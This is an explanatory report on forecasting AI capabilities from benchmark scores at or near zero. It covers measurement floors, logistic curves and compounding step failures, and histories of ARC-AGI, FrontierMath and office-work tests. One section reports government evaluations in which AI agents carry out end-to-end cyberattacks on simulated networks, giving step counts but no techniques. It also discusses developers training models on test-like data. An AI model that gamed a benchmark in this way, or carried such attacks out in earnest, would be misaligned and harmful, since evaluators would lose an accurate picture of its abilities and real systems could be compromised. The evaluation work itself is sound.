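# Forecasting AI capabilities that score zero on current benchmarks

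## What does a score of zero on a benchmark record?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions, others of programming jobs or office work on a simulated desktop. Developers publish their new systems' scores, and forecasters extrapolate from past scores to estimate when systems will manage things they cannot yet do. This works tolerably well while scores are in the middle of the scale. When every current system scores at or near zero, there is hardly any trend to extrapolate, and it is not obvious what a zero is evidence of.

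### From attempts to a score

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a recent benchmark of computer use, illustrates most of the choices that determine how an attempt becomes a score. It sets AI systems 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts, bank records and emails. The system receives screenshots, acts through mouse, keyboard or code, and can take at most 500 steps. When it stops, a program checks the final state of the computer against a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task. An all-or-nothing rule gives one point for a completed task and none for anything less, while a graded rule gives credit for the checkpoints met. The benchmark score is the average over the tasks.

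The scoring rule makes a large difference. The best system in the test, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 20.6% under the all-or-nothing rule and 54.8% under the graded one. None of the systems whose results XLANG Lab plotted by task length completed any of the longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes, though partial scores on those tasks stayed high. The first version of OSWorld had only the all-or-nothing rule. Its successor added the graded one because the all-or-nothing rule gave the same zero to a system that made no useful progress and a system that missed only a last verification step.

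Whether a model scores zero also depends on the number of attempts. With one all-or-nothing attempt at each of 108 tasks, the lowest possible score above zero is 1/108, or 0.9%. With ten attempts at each task, it is 0.09%. A model whose average success rate is well below the lowest possible nonzero score will usually score zero.

### Score, success rate and ability

The observed score records how a system did on one run of a test. The success rate is the probability that the system solves a task under stated conditions. The two differ because language models choose their words partly at random, so two attempts at the same question can end differently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on question i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the expected score on that question and εᵢ is a random part that averages zero over many attempts. Under all-or-nothing scoring, xᵢ is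 the success rate.

Suppose that a system solves each of 50 tasks 1% of the time. If it attempts each task once, it will score exactly zero in about 60% of such tests (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). For all-or-nothing scores, Miller gives the usual standard error as √(s̄(1−s̄)/n), where s̄ is the average score and n is the number of questions. This is a large-sample approximation, and it equals zero when s̄ is zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the system's success rate.

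A success rate also depends on the conditions of the test. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is an inference about capability, not a direct measurement of it. They add terms to the simple equation for the question's phrasing, the model's settings and the surrounding context. These factors shift the result systematically, so repeating the test unchanged will not average out their effects.

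Latent ability is an unobserved quantity, inferred from many results, that researchers assume drives the scores on particular tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts it with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly. Theories differ on what the quantity is. In classical test theory, as Jo and Wilson describe it, capability is the average score a system would get without random error. In item response theory, which came out of the design of human exams, ability is a hidden parameter that combines with the difficulty of each question to set the probability of a correct answer. Two systems with the same accuracy can then receive different ability estimates, since it may matter which questions each got right. But two systems that score zero have both failed every question, so their records are identical and no analysis of that test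 alone can rank them.

### The measurement floor

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives the example of GPT and GPT-2, two early language models from OpenAI. Both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. Both models are so far below the level of the problems that their scores would not reflect the difference between them.

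A test's measurement floor is the lowest score it can give, at which systems of different ability look the same. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by treating a benchmark score as the average of a system's expected success at the difficulty levels where the benchmark has questions. If a system improves only at levels without questions, such as those below the easiest question, its score does not change, however often one repeats the test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes a similar assumption about single questions, which is that a question best distinguishes leading systems when its difficulty matches their ability, and becomes less useful the harder or easier it is for them. A benchmark made up entirely of questions far above the ability of current systems is therefore nearly useless for comparing them, though it may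 be excellent for comparing systems a few years later.

A benchmark's floor can be above 0%. Ho and colleagues note that random guessing on four-option questions scores 25% on average. This chance level is the floor of such a test, so a score of 26% may carry no more information than a 0% on FrontierMath.

### The S-curve

Forecasters usually connect ability to score with an S-curve, which is flat near 0%, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. The common choice is the logistic function:

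score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the system's ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a sets how steep the middle part is. When C equals D the score is 50%. Ho and colleagues use this form across 38 benchmarks, and they arrived at it from a modest starting point: scores should rise roughly in line with ability, except where a benchmark is much too hard or much too easy, and the transitions are probably smooth. (For a test with a 25% chance level, one can squeeze the same curve into the range from 25% to 100%.)

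The table below shows an invented case with a = 1 and D = 10, in which ability rises in steps of 2. The last column assumes a test of 100 equally hard tasks, with one independent attempt at each.

| Ability C | Expected score | Gain over the previous row | Chance of observing exactly 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03% | – | 97% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.2 points | 78% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 1.6 points | 16% |
| 8 | 11.9% | 10.1 points | under 0.001% |
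| 10 | 50% | 38.1 points | practically none |
| 12 | 88.1% | 38.1 points | practically none |

The steps from 2 to 4 and from 8 to 10 are the same size, but the first adds 0.2 percentage points to the benchmark score and the second adds 38. The smaller increase will most likely not show up in a test of 100 attempts.

The log-odds of a success rate p is the logarithm of p/(1−p). On the logistic curve it equals a(C − D), a straight line in ability, and in the table it rises by 2 at each step, from −8 to −6 to −4 and so on. But an observed score of exactly zero has a log-odds of minus infinity, so forecasters can't place it on the line, even though zeros are the results they would most like to place there.

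The formula assumes a particular curve, and a different curve would space the same systems differently, so equal steps in C are equal only on the formula's own scale. The formula also assumes that one number can summarize everything a system can do, which Ho and colleagues say is not true of real systems. For instance, they found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark, and that several of them did worse than predicted on one that involves images. They keep the single number because it is simple and predicts most scores reasonably well, at least on benchmarks with plenty of results.

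### "Below this" and "nothing"

A kitchen scale whose lowest mark is 5 grams shows nothing for a pinch of saffron, which means only that the pinch weighs less than 5 grams. Laboratories have the same problem with substances too dilute to detect. *Analyzing lognormal data*, a guide for experimental scientists, uses the statistical term "left-censored" for such a value, meaning that we know it lies below some limit but not how far below.

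Educational researchers have applied the idea to tests. Zhu and Gonzalez (2017), in *Modeling Floor Effects in Standardized Vocabulary Test Scores*, describe two pupils who both score zero but may differ in ability. In the model they recommend, each pupil has an underlying value y\*. The test shows y\* if it is above the floor, and otherwise shows the floor. Taking floor scores at face value causes practical problems. In their sample of preschool children from low-income Mexican-American families, so many English vocabulary scores were near the bottom of the scale that it was difficult to tell from vocabulary growth which children had received extra teaching.

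The lowest ability a benchmark can detect has to be calculated from the number of tasks, their difficulty and the number of attempts. In the invented case above, a system with an ability of 6.5 would fail all 100 tasks about one time in twenty. A zero on that test is therefore decent evidence that ability lies below roughly 6.5, but it can't distinguish an ability of 5 from an ability of 1.

A zero can also be the true value. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, distinguish a floor score, which stands in for some lower true value, from a true zero, as when someone reports drinking no alcohol. The counterpart for AI systems is a true absence, where a given system's success rate stays at or negligibly near zero however anyone prompts, equips or resources it within a stated budget. An extreme example is predicting a sequence of 100 fair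 coin tosses, where the success rate is one in 2¹⁰⁰ regardless of ability. The logistic curve cannot represent such a task, because its success rate always rises with ability and eventually reaches 50%. Fitting the curve to a row of zeros therefore assumes that the task is not of this sort.

### Two inferences from a zero

People who treat a score of zero as evidence about future models usually make two inferences at once. They infer from the score that the model cannot do the task now, and from that inability that its successors will not be able to do it soon. The evidence for each inference is different, and either can be wrong even if the other is sound.

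A model can score zero on a benchmark and still have the ability being tested. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) reports a model whose answers were no better than random under one style of prompt because it failed to follow the task and the output format. It could score well when the evaluators used an alternative format. Finding this ability took elicitation, which means getting a system to show what it can do through prompts, tools, further training or a larger budget. Misreading the format is only one of several reasons a capable system can score zero.

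GPT-2 on FrontierMath is the opposite case. We can conclude, about as safely as a zero ever allows, that GPT-2 could not solve those problems, since nobody thinks a better prompt would have helped. But it would have been wrong to conclude that future systems couldn't solve them either, because later systems do solve some of them. Even a real inability is specific to one system under one budget, so it does not imply that the next system will share it.

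If a question has a wrong answer key, a capable system will fail it, so a score of zero doesn't show inability. A forecast that scores on that question will stay at zero will still be correct until the key is fixed. With the coin tosses, a zero justifies inferring both that the system lacks the ability and that scores will stay at zero.

Forecasting future scores also requires knowing how far ability lies below the task's difficulty and how fast it is rising. We can't get either from a score of zero. In the invented case, a system at C = 2 and a system at C = 4 will each most likely score zero today. If ability rises by 2 units a year, successors to the first system will reach a score of 50% in four years, and successors to the second in three. At half a unit a year, they will take sixteen and twelve years. If the ability that the task requires is not rising, the score will stay where it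 is.

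## What happened to benchmarks that started near zero?

Language models now solve nearly all the problems in several benchmarks where they once scored 5% or less. On other benchmarks, their scores have barely risen, or the test is too new for anyone to know how long scores will stay near zero. The table gives the scores of leading language models by date. In the ARC-AGI-3 row, "harness" means the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test.

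| Test | What it asks | Scores by date | What affects comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | 0% in 2020; 5% in 2024; 75.7% and 87.5% (on two budgets) in December 2024; 98.5% in November 2026 | The December 2024 model had trained on some of the public tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with rules that take several steps | 3.0% in May 2025; 37.6% in December 2025; 84.6% in February 2026; 95.8% in November 2026 | Developers may have trained models on similar puzzles |
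| FrontierMath Tier 4 (July 2025) | Solve the hardest problems in the FrontierMath collection | About 5% in July 2025; 97.6% in September 2026 | The later score is on a corrected set |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar game in few moves | 0.50% in March 2026; 7.8% and 30.2% in July; 62.7% in September | New scoring rule in April 2026; other harnesses give up to 100% |
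| AA-Briefcase (June 2026) | Complete an office project from thousands of files | 3% of tasks fully solved in June 2026 | – |
| GDPx (November 2026) | Complete long professional assignments in eleven fields | Best model 12% in November 2026; nearly all models 0% in finance and law | Safety filters lowered some scores |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Solve 68 mathematics problems | 2 of 68 | Fixed budget |
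| BIG-bench "flat" tasks | Assorted short tasks contributed by researchers | No model above chance in 2022 | – |

### ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test how well a system learns new rules from very few examples. People need about 30 seconds for a typical task. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the test, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the language model GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 tasks that ARC Prize had kept from the public. A straight line through the two earlier scores would not have reached 75% until around 2080. With about 172 times as much computing, o3 scored 87.5%.

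Several things had changed at once. o3 was a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had also trained it on 75% of the test's public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The attempts were also expensive, at about $26 a task on the smaller budget and $4,560 on the larger. ARC Prize credited the new kind of model, arguing that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more computing power. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) later gave this view some support, reporting that the newest language models still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they have to answer without such reasoning.

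Language models scored near zero for years, but other programs did better from early on. In a 2020 competition with 913 teams, the winner scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize says that simple brute-force search could have reached up to 50% years before o3, while *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, says that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, search was well ahead of GPT-4o. When ARC Prize previewed ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, a small special-purpose learning program called StochasticGoose scored 12.58%, according to the survey. Eight months later, the leading language models all scored below 1% on the full version, though results on the two versions are only roughly comparable. Anyone forecasting when AI will first score well above zero on a test should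 therefore check whether a program other than a language model already has.

ARC-AGI-2 kept ARC-AGI-1's grids but made the rules harder. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that its designers chose tasks that resist brute-force search and checked that people could still do them. People take about five minutes per task. The best language model scored 3.0% in May 2025. By December, ARC Prize (2025) had verified 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly refines its answers. The best score was 84.6% in February 2026, and ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, shows 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. ARC-AGI-2 went from nearly unsolved to mostly solved in about nine months, compared with five years for ARC-AGI-1.

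When the research organization Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in the meantime, so the two scores come from different versions of the test. Fixing faulty problems can raise scores, but it is unlikely to explain most of a rise this large.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaced static puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games and keeps the other 110 private, using 55 of those to test commercial models.

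The score measures how economically a system plays. For each level that the system completes, the basic formula is:

level score = (human's number of actions / system's number of actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions to complete a level and the system needs 20, the system gets 25% for that level. A system that needed 100 actions would get 1% under the formula, but it gets nothing in official runs because ARC Prize stops them at five times the human number of actions to save money. The smallest credit for a completed level is therefore about 4%. Using fewer actions than the human number gives a small bonus. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the game's score and the last 5/15. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

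At launch, the best result was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. On a set of 55 five-level games, completing one first level at human efficiency adds about 0.12% to the total. A score of 0.50% therefore equals about four first levels completed at human efficiency, or about sixteen completed with twice as many actions as a person. A system that completed only the first levels, all at human efficiency, would score 6.7%. These levels are tutorials, which the designers made so easy that random play occasionally completes one. A score below 1% therefore shows very little progress through the games, even though it is above zero.

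ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in making its model's score look less bad, but the figure is plausible, since many testers didn't finish and those slower than the baseline lost credit through the squaring.

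Even the launch scores depend on which version of the scoring rule is used. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.25% for Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for xAI's Grok-4.20. The human baseline then was the second-best of ten players. In April the foundation changed it to roughly the median of those who completed the level, and the revised paper gives 0.40%, 0.50% and 0.10%. Opus therefore overtook Gemini, and Grok rose above zero, without either company releasing anything. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20% even though the new baseline was more lenient, which suggests that something else changed too. Such small differences between scores near zero are poor evidence about which model is ahead.

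Scores did not visibly improve at first. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models, both below the revised score of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, according to Alberto's July commentary, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on 9 July, and on 24 July ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for Anthropic's new model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness in early September.

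Starting from 0.50%, these successive records rose by 1, 6, 22 and 33 percentage points. On the log-odds scale from the previous section, the gains are much closer together, at 1.1, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.4. This is a loose use of the scale, because the score measures efficiency, not a success rate, and the records came at irregular intervals. Still, a rise can look explosive in percentage points and fairly even on another reasonable scale.

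Scores on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the harness. Before the benchmark launched, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses, gave them three of the public games to work from, and then tried the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both ways. Neither game is among the three that the *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the builders worked from, so familiarity may not explain the difference. The Decoder described it as a contrast between a known game and an unfamiliar one, and the paper draws a similar lesson, that such harnesses help on games their builders have seen and not on others. It is safer to say that the harness happened to supply what Opus 4.6 lacked on TR87 but not on BP35. The two zeros therefore had different causes, but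 two games are too few to show how common either cause is.

In July, OpenAI found that the official harness caused part of its models' poor performance. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output as before. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official harness.

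ARC Prize answered that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair, The Decoder reported. However, it tested GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes long conversations. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, at different reasoning settings. With both at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, which is 34 points above the best Standard result, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out.

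TNW also found that a widely repeated comparison, which it had repeated itself, mixes the two harnesses: 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, and those figures are the better basis for extending a trend. The 99.9% is better evidence of whether any system can now play these games, because people who use Astra for real work will normally have the features that the adapter switches on.

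Leading models seem to have lost most of their points on levels they never completed, rather than through the squared formula's penalty for inefficient play. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games, but it found that once a leading model had worked out how a game operated, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The squaring still matters for brute-force programs, which finish levels but waste many actions.

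ARC Prize's list for November shows 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. It doesn't give the harness for each score, and it shows 99.95% for Astra, so these figures should not be compared with the 62.7%. Many new models still scored near zero. Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scored 0.17% in October, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, with a similar 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, scored 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may come from the harness. When people say that a benchmark has left the floor, they mean the best systems have, and the typical new system may still score near zero.

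### Where scores are still low

AA-Briefcase, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, gives a model an office project that would take weeks, along with thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported in June 2026 that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the 91 tasks, or about three of them. As with OSWorld 2.0, the score is low partly because a task counts only if the model meets every criterion. At least one model passed 50% on 60 of the tasks, and none did on the other 31. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

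GDPx is harder to interpret because it is so new. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, released it on 2 November 2026, and Under30CEO summarized the results. Each task puts the model in a simulated workplace, usually with an eight-hour limit. In the finance example, a fund is buying a majority stake in a snack company, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Scores are pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, measured over three attempts per task, and every field counts equally. The best model scored 12% overall, and nearly every model scored 0% in finance and in law. If the best model also scored 0% in both, it averaged nearly 15% in the other nine fields.

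Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra, both close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's list, each led some of the GDPx fields. Their success at working out unfamiliar games had evidently not brought general success at long professional assignments. SemiAnalysis also noted that safety filters had lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so the results in those fields partly reflect what developers allow. No reason is given to think that filters explain the zeros in finance and law. Under30CEO takes those zeros as a sign that people should keep checking such work for now, which is sensible advice about current products. But the test has no history yet, so its results can't show how long models will keep scoring zero.

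FrontierMath Erdős belongs to the same family of mathematics tests as Tier 4, but AI systems solved 2 of its 68 problems (2.9%) in a run with a fixed budget. The near-perfect score on Tier 4 evidently doesn't carry over to every hard set of mathematics problems, though a larger budget might have produced more solutions.

The oldest entry in the table comes from Wei and colleagues (2022), who reviewed BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by many researchers. They listed as "flat" the tasks on which no model of any size did better than chance. The models included the largest of their day, so no size then available was enough on its own. The label describes only the models of 2022, and later models could do better on the same tasks.

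### Selection effects

The benchmarks in the first half of the table were designed to start near zero, so they are weak evidence that a score near zero usually means success within a year or two. ARC Prize describes its series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, and it makes a new version when models close the old gap. It tried o3 on draft ARC-AGI-2 tasks in 2024, before releasing the test, and expected a score below 30%. Designers who work this way choose tasks a little beyond the best current systems. If those systems are improving at all, these are the tasks they are most likely to solve next.

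Designers also remove tasks that nobody can do. A game entered ARC-AGI-3 only if at least two of ten ordinary people finished it on first sight, so the benchmark can't contain anything like the coin tosses of the previous section. A forecaster may instead care about an ability because it is dangerous or worth a lot of money. An ability chosen that way hasn't been tested for whether people can do it. It may be far beyond current systems, or impossible, so the speed at which scores rose on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence about it.

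Once a benchmark is public, developers can train for it, as OpenAI openly did with o3. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that the leading reasoning models had trained on large numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether deliberately or not. In the method it describes, a model invents similar puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of examples. Keeping the test tasks secret doesn't help much if they closely resemble the invented ones.

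A remark in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think is fairly convincing evidence that the model had been trained on ARC-AGI data. ARC-AGI tasks represent colours as numbers, and the model correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test. The remark doesn't show how much of the model's score came from that training. The winning entry in the 2025 competition, from a team at NVIDIA, is a better indication of what such training can do. It used a small model, with about 4 billion parameters, and synthetic puzzles, and it scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks. At the start of that year, the best language models scored about 3%.

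ARC Prize made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. This makes direct imitation less useful but doesn't rule out training on games of the same general type. Claude Opus 5 came out four months after the benchmark launched, which left some time for such training. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize attributed the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning, but the score alone isn't enough to determine whether the lead came from better reasoning or from training on similar games.

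Someone predicting a benchmark score should treat training for the test as a normal cause of progress, and ask whether developers have a reason to do it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper expects automation to come first in areas where models already have the knowledge, programs can check the answers exactly and the investment pays. Prize money and regular mentions in launch announcements also give developers a strong reason to train for a test. Someone predicting a broad ability, using the benchmark as a proxy, should give a rise in the score less weight because of such training.

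The fast risers are also not independent of each other. One foundation made three of the four, and models from the same few companies set the records on all of them. The September 2026 entries for ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 are both from GPT-6 Astra. If one new training method raises scores on all four benchmarks, their rises from near zero may be closer to one event than to four. ARC-AGI-1 took five years to pass 50%, ARC-AGI-2 took about nine months, and ARC-AGI-3 took under six months. This shortening doesn't isolate the speed of AI progress, because more developers were paying attention each time and the tasks differed.

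Uneven attention also distorts the record. A famous benchmark's designers, AI developers and the press all write about it when models start to do well. If scores stay at zero and people lose interest, researchers may stop testing new models on a benchmark, and its last published score remains zero even if newer models could do better. Scores on GDPx and AA-Briefcase have had only weeks or months to rise, compared with five years for ARC-AGI-1, so it is too early to count them as having failed to rise.

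None of these histories gives a base rate, meaning the share of near-zero benchmarks whose scores rise above the floor within a given time. Estimating one would require listing every benchmark that was near zero on some past date, before knowing how later models scored on it, and then running current models on all of them, including the forgotten ones. The list of flat tasks in Wei and colleagues would be a good place to start, because they compiled it in 2022, before anyone knew which of the tasks later models would solve.

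## How can a system improve while its score stays at zero?

Under an all-or-nothing rule like AA-Briefcase's, a system can get much better at the parts of a task while its score stays at zero. The more parts the task has, the longer this can last.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that a task has n steps and that all of them must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened at the others, the whole task succeeds with probability

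P = pⁿ

Four bug fixes that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026), an analysis of tests built from long tasks, uses such an example to warn that longer tasks have more places to fail, so a low score on them doesn't by itself show that length causes any special difficulty.

The effect is much stronger with 32 steps. The third column of the table below gives the average number of steps a system completes before its first failure, which is p(1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p).

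| Success rate per step | Success rate on all 32 steps | Average steps before the first failure | Chance that at least one of ten runs finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4.0 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 | 88% |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 | practically certain |

Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% halves the errors and doubles how far an average run gets, but ten runs would probably still all fail. Raising it from 90% to 95% halves the errors again, and at least one of the ten will probably finish. Someone who records only finished runs would see no progress from the first improvement and a breakthrough from the second. An even larger gain, from 50% to 80% per step, would make a system over three million times more likely to finish, but testers would still see a zero.

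Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length of task that a system completes at a given success rate s:

n = ln(s)/ln(p)

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes half of its attempts at a 69-step task. If its accuracy rises to 99.5% per step, it finishes half of its attempts at a 138-step task. A test of single steps would show this doubling as a gain of half a percentage point. The same improvement can therefore go unnoticed both on short tasks, where scores are near 100%, and on very long ones, where they are near zero.

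Their experiment shows this with a task that needs no planning. They gave language models a list of common words, each with an assigned number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Larger models lasted considerably longer, although their first-turn scores left almost no room for improvement.

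The same arithmetic applies to working time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a system with a constant chance of failing in each equal stretch of a task, so that its success rate falls exponentially with task length. If its half-life is one hour, it completes half of the tasks that take a person one hour, and would succeed at a 20-hour task about once in a million attempts. Doubling the half-life to two hours raises that rate to about one in a thousand, and further doublings raise it to 3%, 18% and 42%. Most tests would not detect the first doubling, although it lengthened the half-life by the same factor as the last.

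### What independence leaves out

The formula assumes that one failed step ends the task, but real systems can often notice a mistake and try again. If a system always notices and gets one fresh attempt at each failed step, its success rate per step becomes 1 − (1 − p)². A first-try rate of 80% then becomes 96%, and the success rate on 32 steps is 27% instead of 0.08%. A model can therefore start scoring above zero because it has become better at checking its work, even if it makes as many mistakes as before. Retries also let the score rise at lower first-try rates. Without them, the score rises from about 3% to 72% as the first-try rate goes from 90% to 99%. With one retry, most of that rise happens between 70% and 90%.

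A single hard step has the opposite effect. Suppose 31 steps each succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 1% of the time. The whole task succeeds in 0.7% of attempts, and making the other 31 steps perfect would only raise this to 1%. The success rate on the whole task is proportional to the success rate on the hard step, so it will rise as gradually or suddenly as that rate does. The average number of completed steps also stops rising once most runs reach the hard step. If that step comes early, testers learn nothing about how the system would do on the later steps.

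An error in one step can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of a model's earlier turns, and the more they planted, the worse the model did on turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models did not. *Benchmarking the Residual* describes a similar problem on ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix several bugs in one project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. For a chain of three bugs, which is about the average length, multiplying these rates gives a 20% chance of fixing all three in the first case and 5% in the second.

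In other tests, the formula predicts pass rates that are far too low. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in *APIFlow-Bench* on chains of up to 20 linked jobs that involve sending requests to a web service, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. The models passed 93% of the jobs when given each one on its own. Multiplying the single-job pass rates for each chain gives a predicted pass rate of 41% on the 20-job chains, but the models passed 74%.

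Part of the gap comes from the grading, which covers only the last job and the earlier jobs it depends on, so a mistake in any other job may not affect the score. Wan and colleagues also think that success is correlated within a chain, since a model that can do the first jobs in a given setting tends to be able to do the later ones. Models passed two of the nine chains only 4% and 18% of the time, but averaged about 92% on the other seven. These figures leave out two more chains that no model ever passed, and including them brings the overall pass rate down to 61%. The models seem to have failed at a few hard points rather than faced a small, constant risk at every job. If so, the number of jobs is a poor guide to how hard a chain is.

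### Two simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tracked models on two tasks where counting finished runs gives a very different impression of progress than counting finished steps. In each task, an AI agent has to carry out a cyberattack from beginning to end on a simulated computer network with no defenders. The attack takes 32 steps on a company's network and 7 on an industrial control system.

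| Model | 32-step company network | 7-step industrial network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 steps on average | – |
| Best models up to February 2026 | 9.8 steps on average; no run finished | 1.2–1.4 steps on average, 3 at most; no run finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 steps on average; 3 of 10 runs finished | No run finished |
| Later version of Mythos Preview (May 2026) | 6 of 10 runs finished | 3 of 10 runs finished |

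AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released over eighteen months. All seven scored zero for finished runs on the company network. But the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the best single run completed 22. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first finished runs in April 2026.

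The table overstates the last increase because AISI measured the 1.7 and the 9.8 with a limit of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and the 22 with a limit of 100 million. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with the larger limit, so the gain at the same limit was from 16 to 22. This moderate improvement raised the number of finished runs from none in ten to three in ten.

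Steps also differ in how much work they take. The best early run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%). (It later raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.) The remaining steps would take longer on average, so the step count overstated how much of the work was done.

### Could the step counts have dated the first completion?

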